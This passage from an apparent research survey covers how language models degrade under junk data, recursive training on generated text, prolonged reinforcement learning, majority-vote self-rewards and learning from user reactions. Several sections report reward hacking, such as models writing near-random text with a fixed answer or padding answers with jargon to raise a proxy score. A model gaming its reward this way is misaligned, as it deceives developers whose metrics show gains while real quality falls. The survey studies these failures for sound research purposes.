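A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge after training on only junk text. There is no reported control run for this model, so training on ordinary text might have caused a similar loss.

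The experiment also used very little text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updates models of similar size with 6 billion to 40 billion tokens of filtered web text, thousands of times as much. Real training data are also far more mixed. Xing and colleagues calculate that social media and similar user-written text make up about 17% of The Pile, a public pre-training dataset. Their experiment is good evidence that a small update from one narrow source can quickly damage a model, but it provides little evidence about models trained on the same posts among trillions of other tokens, or about posts from other platforms.

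The closest thing to an outside replication is inconclusive. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia-1B on 5,000 random samples from a 90% junk pool modelled on the Brain Rot data. The model's score on the common-words test fell from 2.1% to 1.2%, but its ARC-Challenge score rose from 26.9% to 28.3%. Guessing gives about 25% on four-option questions, so the model was too weak for these tests to reveal much. After 20 passes through the samples, it even got worse at predicting junk posts, which suggests overfitting.

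The work mainly aimed to filter training data. A 32-billion-parameter model compared each candidate text with 200 examples of good text, using the gradients in its output layer. The comparison approximates the product g_A·g_B from the earlier interference formula, with the good text as the target. Good text made up 87.6% of the 5,000 highest-scoring candidates, compared with 10% of the whole pool. After training on this selection, Pythia-1B scored 4.1% on the common-words test and 26.6% on ARC-Challenge. The filter clearly found good text, but these scores are too low to show how much a more capable model would benefit.

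### How model collapse removes rare cases

Machine-generated text can harm a model even if no single passage is bad. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) brought this problem to wide attention. In it, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues considered what happens when text from one language model makes up most of the next model's training data. They found that indiscriminate training on such text causes irreversible defects, which they call model collapse.

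Suppose, for example, that a model generates descriptions of 100 patients, each with a 99% chance of having a common illness and a 1% chance of having a rare one. The next model is trained to match the proportions in that sample. The chance that none of the 100 patients has the rare illness is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model assigns the rare illness a probability of zero, and later models trained the same way will never generate it.

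The rare illness may also become more common by luck, and its average share over many such experiments stays at 1%. But it can disappear for good in any generation, and the chance that it has done so rises to 53% after two generations and to more than 80% after ten. An illness that starts at 10% has only about a 0.003% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

If this continues without any real data, a single outcome eventually remains. Each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so the rare illness would replace the common one in 1% of cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the same reduction to a single outcome in language models.

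Common sampling settings speed up the loss of rare cases. A language model's temperature controls how strongly it favours its most probable outputs. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which cuts the share of the rare illness from 1% to about 0.01% in one generation.

Real models do not simply copy the proportions in their training data, and they can assign some probability to cases they have never seen. This may slow the loss, but it also introduces new errors. Xie and Hu's review lists two sources of error besides limited samples: models that cannot represent the true pattern of the data, and imperfect training.

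Model collapse differs from catastrophic forgetting because rare cases are missing from the training data, so even a new network trained on that data would not learn them.

### Keeping the original data

The example assumes that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites 2024 work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that challenged this assumption and found that accumulating data protects against collapse.

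A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each model estimates the average of some quantity with variance σ², and then generates n examples for the next model. If these replace the old data, every generation adds an error of σ²/n, so the expected squared error after T generations is Tσ²/n. If the developer keeps all earlier data, the new examples make up only 1/k of the data in generation k, and their random error counts for correspondingly less:

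expected squared error = (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement, but only 1.63 times under accumulation. Even so, the error never falls below the first model's, because the generated examples contain no new information about the world. The training set also keeps growing, so the original data make up a shrinking share of it.

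Fresh real data can restore what a model has lost. If 10 of the 100 patients in each generation are real, an illness that has disappeared has about a 10% chance of returning in each new generation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

Other theoretical work seems to point the opposite way. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. For example, suppose 0.1% of the data come from a faulty model whose average is wrong by one standard deviation, σ. The combined average is wrong by 0.001σ, however many examples there are. The square of this error is 0.000001σ², which is as large as the expected squared random error with a million examples. Beyond that point, adding more of the same mixture hardly helps.

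These results are compatible because accumulating data stops the error from growing without limit but doesn't necessarily let it keep shrinking. Guo and colleagues note that researchers have used eight different definitions of model collapse, which makes such disagreements hard to settle.

Xie and Hu conclude that mixing in generated data is safe only while its share stays below a limit that depends on the task. They also describe collapse as nearly impossible to reverse. This is true of a model that can learn only from its own output, but a developer who has kept the original data can train a new model on it.

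Developers can keep the human text they already have, but separating human from AI-generated writing is harder in new text. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* cites the marketing agency Graphite's estimate that nearly half of newly published web content appears to be AI-generated. The figure is only a rough guide to what a developer would collect, because Graphite sells AI-based marketing services and people still read mostly human writing.

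### Ten generations of self-training

Guo and colleagues tested how language changes when a model is repeatedly trained on generated text. They started with 50,000 passages from The Pile and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B over ten generations, using text that the previous generation had produced. They restarted from the original weights each time, so any decline had to come from the data rather than from accumulated damage to the network.

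Their measure of structure checks whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammar, as in "Ann sold a car to Ben" and "The baker sold a cake to the nurse". They also used COGS, a test of how well a model handles new combinations of familiar words and structures. In one version of the experiment, they kept all the generated text. In another, they kept the best 70% of passages, as scored by a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, on three tasks: answering questions from the passage, checking that its sentences were consistent and summarising it accurately.

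| Generation | Structure, no filter | Structure, task-based filter | COGS, no filter | COGS, task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Without a filter, both scores rose for three generations and then fell well below their starting points. A developer who stopped checking after the third generation would have seen only improvement. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not help; the structure score still fell to 0.33. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

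The structure score might have risen early on only because the models were tidying up messy human text. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment using artificial passages with completely regular grammar. The score still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, so this is weaker evidence than the main result.

Rare forms disappeared first, as in the example with the two illnesses. After ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular verb forms became 42.7% less frequent overall. By the third generation, the models had started to replace "wrung" with "wringed", while the much more common "went" mostly remained through all ten. Generating fewer passages or lowering the temperature made structure start to decline earlier.

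### What a filter can preserve

Unlike a random filter, the task-based filter adds information from outside the loop, because a larger model judges which passages are worth keeping. Scoring with a model from a different family gave similar results, so the benefit did not depend on the scorer resembling the generator. But the experiment does not show that a model could maintain its abilities by judging its own output. Reinforcement learning rewards also select among a model's outputs, and they can fail in different ways.

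Even the task-based filter did not preserve the original language. Irregular verb forms became 15.3% less frequent, and the filtered text became more regular than what people write, with a final structure score of 0.48 compared with the 0.43 that Guo and colleagues measured in human writing.

A filter can also speed up the loss of rare cases if it rejects them more often. Suppose it keeps 70% of the passages about a common illness but only 50% of those about a rare one, perhaps because the scoring model is less accurate on that topic. The share of passages about the rare illness then falls by more than a quarter each generation, from 1% to about 0.035% after ten. The average quality score could rise throughout, so the developer would have to measure separately how many passages about rare illnesses pass the filter.

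## Experiments that train on a reward for a long time

Reinforcement learning, like the filters described in the previous section, selects among a model's own outputs, and repeats this after every update. This usually helps at first, but prolonged training can go wrong in three ways. In over-optimisation, a proxy reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls. In rise and collapse, the score on the target task climbs and then drops, although the task and reward stay the same. In narrowing, the model solves more problems on the first attempt but fewer when it gets many attempts.

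Reinforcement learning tends to harm a model's performance on other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning does. The experiments below mostly concern harm to its performance on the task it is being trained on.

### True quality against a proxy reward

Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores as the reward. The reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model trains for too long against an imperfect reward model.

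Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. The true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

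The curves were smooth when the researchers plotted the true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. For reinforcement learning, the curve was:

true reward = d × (α − β ln d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. This leaves the weights alone, but it also moves the outputs away from the original distribution:

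true reward = d × (α − βd)

α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly they turn into losses. Setting the slope to zero shows that true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, reinforcement learning reaches its highest true reward, 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4. By a KL of 55, the gain has fallen to zero. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a KL of about 20.

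In the experiments, larger proxy reward models did have a lower β, but a larger language model peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### Why the true reward turns down

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to cause the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. When the proxy increases, the true reward then increases by half as much on average, and the rest of the increase is noise.

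Gao and colleagues think the fall mainly comes from outputs unlike the ones the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself. Training then lengthens the answers to the point where extra length no longer helps, and the reward model has seen too few answers that long to score them correctly.

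An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so picking those with the highest scores does no harm. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether they favour the outputs that training makes more common.

### More recent evidence of over-optimisation

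Later work found the same pattern in methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula from reinforcement learning also fits these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the pattern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how many comparisons a developer needs. They used a true reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory, the best achievable gain with M comparisons and a KL limit of K grows roughly as:

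√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Once the distance K from the original model exceeds about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra comparisons also increase the gain very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The formula fitted the measured peaks closely, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test a full reinforcement learning run.

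Collecting new comparisons during training should help. If a developer updates the reward model k times, and each update restores the original α and β, the formula of Gao and colleagues gives an additional gain of βd ln k. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) suggests that this is optimistic. Updates brought its reward model back into line with an expert model's judgements, but when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, over-optimisation returned within 200 steps every time. A version that also learned from the expert's written comments was more robust.

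Reward models that reason before giving a score do not reliably solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which these models beat simpler reward models on validation tests but lost much, and often all, of this advantage once a language model trained against them.

The losses can be large. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on a proxy for good legal reasoning went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007, so a low KL divergence does not rule out a loss of accuracy.

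A reward that gives partial credit can hide a decline. If the right answer is "1912" and a search agent answers "in April 1912", the answer scores 0.5 on F1, a common measure of word overlap, but 0 on an exact-match test. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. User ratings are also a proxy, and they contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

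### Rise and collapse on an unchanged task

Some dangers remain even with a better reward. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on programming problems. A program ran each solution and gave it a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed, so the reward measured almost exactly what the model was supposed to do.

In one 200-step run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by the end. New tasks cannot explain the fall, because the dataset and the reward did not change, and the model failed at the kind of problem it was still practising. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthened useful habits from pre-training, then concentrated the model on a few brittle ones. The training data changed even though the problems stayed the same, because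 each update changed the solutions the model learned from next. Similarly, the simulated robot that stopped walking was on a floor with constant friction, but its training data changed as its behaviour did.

That run used a single random seed, so Lin also ran sequences of ten rounds with 20 steps each, mostly with five seeds. These sequences compared two update rules. REINFORCE raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. GRPO first subtracts the average reward of the answers to the same problem, so it makes better-than-average answers more probable and worse ones less probable.

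The table gives the average success rate at the end of the tenth round. With early stopping, each round started from the previous round's best checkpoint and ended about three steps after the point where the previous round had peaked. The memory method recorded how earlier rounds had gone and used that record to shorten or reject later ones.

| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
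|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with memory of earlier rounds | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

Early stopping nearly doubled the larger model's final score under REINFORCE. However, this combination was run only three times, and its 95% confidence interval (14.1% to 28.0%) overlaps with that of plain REINFORCE (5.2% to 18.3%). Adding early stopping to GRPO improved two of three runs. The third was doing well until the last round, when its score fell to zero.

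GRPO did not prevent the drop within rounds. In the larger model, the average fall from a round's peak to its end was 17.6 percentage points under REINFORCE and 16.5 under GRPO. GRPO finished higher mainly because more of the improvement carried over from one round to the next.

Part of this fall may be due to chance, because the peak is the highest of 20 scores. If the scores varied randomly around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 9 points, the peak would still be about 17 points above the final score on average.

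Another of Lin's experiments suggests that single scores vary a lot. A run restarted from step 50 of the long run ended at 81% and another restarted from step 150 ended at 0%, but their scores averaged 27% and 24% over all 20 steps.

The measured loss of ability also depends on the test. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% on a set of held-out Python problems, and none of the methods in the table scored higher. After five rounds of REINFORCE, models scored an average of 12.3% on the same kind of test but 41.5% on another set of Python problems. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% on that second set. The long run is a striking example of collapse, but the ten-round experiments give a much less certain estimate of how much ability the models lost.

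### Penalties that did not prevent the collapse

To try to keep the larger model's outputs from changing too much, Lin added a penalty on change and trained the model for three rounds of 50 steps. Every run reached a success rate of at least 94% at some point in every round.

| Penalty on KL divergence | End of round 1 | End of round 2 | End of round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
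| Constant | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Stronger in each round | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to the damaged version that each round started from. That may be true of the later rounds, but the first round started from an undamaged model and still ended in collapse. Lin labels the constant penalty "EWC", after the method that protects important weights, but it acts on the model's outputs. The experiment therefore does not show whether a penalty on the weights would work.

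Gao and colleagues had also found little benefit from a KL penalty. In their runs, the true reward at a given distance from the starting model was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the model stop moving sooner, much like early stopping. They warn that other training settings might change this result.

### Better first attempts, fewer solvable problems

A model's score can keep rising while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. The usual test compares pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) to pass@k for a large k. In this invented example, a base model and a copy trained by reinforcement learning try two problems.

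| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@64 | 86% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for a user who asks once, but the base model is better for a developer who can generate 64 answers and check them all.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models. As *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises their work, trained models did better than their base models when each had a few samples, but the base models often caught up when both had many. This suggested that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Whether it also teaches new abilities is still an open question, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026).

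*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) directly supports this view. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain came from better formatting of the answers, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

If the base model catches up with the trained model at large k, this shows only that the base model had unused abilities. The trained model has lost abilities only if its pass@k falls below the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says that this sometimes happens with standard training.

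More attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly, as with the multiple-choice questions described earlier, but they don't help a trained model that always gives the same wrong answer. *Primitives and Paths* therefore treats pass@k as only one indication of what a model can reach.

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) studied models trained on their own outputs over repeated rounds. Their benchmark scores went up, but their outputs became less varied and they did worse on problems unlike those in training, a pattern the researchers call "self-improvement reversal".

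### Why less variety stops further learning

Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's solutions even if the reward treats all correct solutions equally. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 30% of its attempts and by another in 2%. Both methods earn a reward of 1, but training reinforces the common one 15 times as often because the model uses it 15 times as often. The common method soon replaces the rare one, which might have been the only method that worked on a harder problem.

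Training reinforces only what the model produces, so the model can then no longer learn from the method it has lost. With 16 attempts per problem, a solution with a 1% chance per attempt appears at least once in about 15% of sets of attempts, but in only 1.6% if its chance falls to 0.1%.

GRPO also needs differences within a group. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, each reward equals the average and the update is zero. For a problem with a success rate of p, the chance of such a group is:

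p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

This is about 3% when p is 20%, but 85% when p is 1% or 99%. A model that almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others therefore stops improving, even though many problems remain unsolved. This differs from the loss of plasticity described earlier, because the network might still learn the missing solutions if someone else supplied examples of them.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that the hardest problems most need new methods but give standard training no signal. It proposes a curriculum, an order of training that builds up to such problems, and reports that this can help a model solve problems its base model could not.

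### Rewarding the majority answer

When developers do not know the right answer to a problem, they can sample many answers from the model and reward those that match the most common one. The most common answer is often right, so this can work well at first, but the method also rewards the model for matching that answer when it is wrong.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this on a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, sampling 32 answers per problem. Early on, the model improved about as fast as a copy trained on the true answers, and at its peak it was roughly twice as accurate as before training. On a large set of difficult problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 steps. Accuracy on other tests then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost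 any question, which earned the highest possible reward.

Training on majority votes succeeds early on because the wrong votes barely change the direction of the average update. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared the average update from majority votes with the update from true answers at the start of training, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The votes gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the answers, but the two updates pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means identical). Over the first 20 steps, however, the votes became steadily more concentrated.

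He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show where this leads. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a KL penalty, fully optimising the reward changes p to:

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right one 35%, with β = 1. One full update raises the wrong answer to 64% and lowers the right one to 21%. After three updates, they are at 93% and 4%. Each real training step makes only part of a full update, but He and colleagues proved that the initial majority answer still ends at 100% if it stays in the majority and each step increases its probability.

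The danger is greatest for hard problems. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that in one model, the majority answer was correct less often when the majority was smaller. *Co-RL* (2026) proves, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that training lowers the probability of the correct answer whenever it starts below 50%.

Other rewards based on a model's own confidence failed too. He et al. tested five self-generated rewards on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower (ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, and a hundred give 0.003%), so the model learned to write very short ones. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. Even with the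 most stable settings for majority voting, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

This failure differs from the model collapse described in the previous section, in which rare cases disappear from copied text. It also does not necessarily erase knowledge. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers from a Qwen model after 846 steps of training on majority votes. For a chemistry question, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same with a physics problem. In these examples at least, the model could still reason correctly, but training had taught it to ignore that reasoning in its final answer.

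Reversing a collapse can be harder than preventing one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gradually changed a setting that encourages varied answers and found that a collapsed model recovered only when the setting was well above the level at which a healthy one had collapsed, so restoring the old setting after a collapse may not be enough.

### What kept other runs stable

Long training does not always end in decline. When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on the true answers to the same difficult problems, it kept improving gradually past the point where the majority-vote version collapsed.

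They also found three ways to make training on majority votes safer. The simplest was to stop early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a validation set with known answers, containing 1% of the training problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. Another was to collect all the majority answers from the original model before training and keep them fixed. Some of these labels were wrong, but the model could no longer raise its reward by changing its own vote. Training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy.

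The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The model then kept improving over three passes through the data and did almost as well as when trained on true answers for the whole set. Selecting problems on which a large majority of the model's answers agreed worked as well as selecting them by their true success rate, so a developer could choose the problems without knowing any answers.

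Very small datasets can be stable for a different reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, it soon gave the same answer to a given problem almost every time. As the disagreement between its answers disappeared, the updates faded. Accuracy stayed high, but the model stopped learning. Small datasets also prevented collapse in experiments by He and colleagues.

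For longer training, He and colleagues favour rewards that come from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof. These checks do not become easier to satisfy because the model grows more confident. In their preliminary test, a model that learned from checking its solutions kept improving without the collapse seen with the other rewards.

A reliable check is not enough to prevent collapse, though, since Lin's models collapsed with a grader that ran their programs. The stable run on true answers used more than 17,000 problems, compared with 50 per round in Lin's description of the set-up, and sampled 32 answers to each problem instead of 16. It also judged each answer against the others for the same problem, which plain REINFORCE does not do. This comparison alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because GRPO makes it too and did not prevent the falls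 within rounds. The number of problems is a plausible cause, but testing it would require changing only that number and keeping the model, the grader and the update rule the same.

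## Simulated deployments in which a system learns from use

Most experiments in the previous section used a fixed set of problems and a program that computed the reward. A system that learns from its everyday work often has no such program, so something else must decide which attempts it learns from. In a simulated deployment, experimenters can hide the true outcomes from the system and regularly test it on tasks it never trains on.

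### Learning each night from the day's work

Kongsilp, whose year-long simulation was discussed earlier, ran 127 simulations with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Most used the smaller model and WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model read a shopping request, then searched and browsed until it bought something or reached the 15-step limit. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 100 on how well the purchase matched the request.

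The model attempted 30 new requests a day. At night, a program trained a LoRA adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and replayed the 150 most recent training examples. The model was tested regularly on 50 requests that it never trained on, and scored about 13 before any learning.

In the first experiment, the runs differed mainly in the judge. The table gives average exam scores.

| Judge | How it decides | Day 7 | Day 14 |
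|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Accepts attempts that score at least 50 | 62 | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | Accepts attempts that the simulated user praised | – | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Reviews its own steps and purchase | 55 | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Also reads what the user said | 45 | 23.1 |
| No learning | – | – | 14.2 |

All nine completed runs in which the model judged itself scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. On average they still scored higher than the model that did not learn, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. The results were clearer in the year-long runs, where three of the five models that judged themselves with the user's words ended at 0, while a model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

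Changing the adapter did not prevent the decline. Kongsilp tried four designs, including two that froze older adapters and added new ones. Each averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14.

Training mostly changed how often the model completed a purchase. Its exam score is roughly the share of requests on which it bought something multiplied by the average score of those purchases. Before training, it bought something on 19% of requests and scored 67 on those, which gives about 13. After 14 days of learning from true outcomes, it bought something on 99% and scored 63, which gives about 62, so it had learned to complete purchases without getting better at choosing products. In the 12 runs that had collapsed to a score of 3 or less by day 14, it bought something on only 4% of requests, though it may still have been able to choose a suitable product.

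### Polite users and failed purchases

When a model judges itself, learning also changes the judge. Kongsilp therefore trained a separate model to read users' reactions and kept its weights fixed during each run. With a simulated user who reacted plainly to the outcome, runs using the separate model averaged 39.7 on day 14, compared with 16.1 for self-judged runs, although the separate model accepted at most seven attempts in any run.

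The next experiment used a more realistic user, whose reactions included vague replies and polite ways of giving up. A second version of the reader scored some of these as approval. For example, when the model bought nothing for a shopper who had asked for men's loafers, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score. In three of the five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night. Those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

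The third version first checked whether the reaction clearly judged the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of five runs with this version scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

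The four successful runs then declined, from scores between 36 and 44 on day 30 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, close to where the untrained model had started. Runs that learned from true outcomes still averaged 62. Only 2% to 10% of the lessons in the declining runs were failures, so bad lessons do not easily explain the decline.

These runs gained only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs with true outcomes. The shortage of lessons alone may not be the cause, because the first version of the reader accepted even fewer attempts and most of its runs kept their gains for two weeks. Overfitting is another possibility, because at two lessons a day each lesson would stay in the replayed set for about three weeks and the model would train on it many times. Kongsilp leaves the question open and suggests testing it by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

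### When the customer cannot see the result

The simulated shoppers knew whether a purchase was right, but real customers often don't, so Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customer. It could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had made the right change.

The third version of the reader interpreted the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The table shows the share of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed on the first day and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

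| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| Reader of reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |

Even correct lessons lowered the overall score. The small models succeeded most often on airline tasks, so these made up 72% of the lessons from true outcomes. Performance fell most on telecom, which the model never practised. The difference between the judges is clearest in the airline column. Changes of less than about 10 points may be noise, and the experiment had no comparison run without learning.

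The smaller model declined less when it learned from reactions (21% to 15%) than when it learned from true outcomes (21% to 13%). Kongsilp attributes its survival partly to its learning from only about two conversations a day.

### How failures get into the lessons

Across 97 WebShop runs of 14 days each, runs with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Without the runs with true outcomes, it was −0.61.

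A high share of failures can be an effect of decline as well as a cause. If the model succeeds in a share s of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and f of the failures, then:

share of failures among lessons = (1 − s) × f / ((1 − s) × f + s × a)

Suppose a model learns from the attempts that a judge accepts, and the judge accepts 60% of successes and 5% of failures. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, about 5% of the accepted attempts are failures. That share rises to 32% at a success rate of 15%, and to 80% at a success rate of 2%. A weaker model therefore learns from a larger share of failures, which can weaken it further.

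The first night is better evidence that bad lessons cause the decline, because all the runs start at about the same level. Of 20 WebShop runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run had never learned from anything.

### What small models and simulated users leave uncertain

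A larger model may judge its own work better, but Kongsilp did not test this. It would also start from a higher success rate. With the judge in the example above, if a model succeeded 90% of the time, failures would make up less than 1% of its lessons. The collapses may therefore be typical of models that start out weak. WebShop's main skill, finishing a purchase, is also unusually easy to gain and lose.

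The results also depend on how politely the simulated users behaved. When the model bought nothing, the realistic shopper was programmed to give up politely half the time, but real shoppers might complain more often or say nothing. The third reader was designed after the second had failed, and its training guide included an almost identical example of a shopper politely giving up, so its success with the same simulated shopper is not an independent test. The runs differed in retries as well as in the judge. On WebShop, the model had no retries in runs with true outcomes, but with the other judges it could retry rejected attempts and learn from the corrected versions.

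Some real systems can measure outcomes without interpreting what people say. The Lyft system that Behdin and colleagues describe, for example, is closer to the true-outcome judge than to one that interprets people's reactions.

### New domains and changing facts

How a system should store what it learns is a separate question from how good its lessons are. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods, including rewriting the model's instructions, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and compressing text into a reusable form. It used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which went through prepared stages of new material instead of learning from its own daily work.

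In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and finally about biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, improved finance scores by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A system can therefore get worse at something it has just learned even when its weights don't change. The only method that ended at or above the untrained model's score in all three areas was a form of fine-tuning that also keeps the model close to its own earlier outputs.

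The same method did badly when facts changed. At each of three stages, the model was trained on 500 facts that had changed in Wikipedia over the previous month. Its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the changes were only edits to wording or formatting. A second version of the test excluded these edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. The loss of unchanged facts then largely disappeared, but ordinary fine-tuning and the method that had preserved all three subjects also failed to learn the new facts.

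The researchers changed the training data and the scoring together, so it is unclear how much of the first decline was real. Training on meaningless edits could have made the system less capable, or strict scoring could have exaggerated small changes.

No method was best throughout. Reinforcement learning with GRPO handled changing facts well but got worse at using companies' annual reports to predict whether their share prices would rise. The reward was much noisier on the share-price task, since a share price can fall after a good report. With only 50 test reports per year, chance alone typically moves a yearly score by about 7 percentage points.

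### Repeated personalisation

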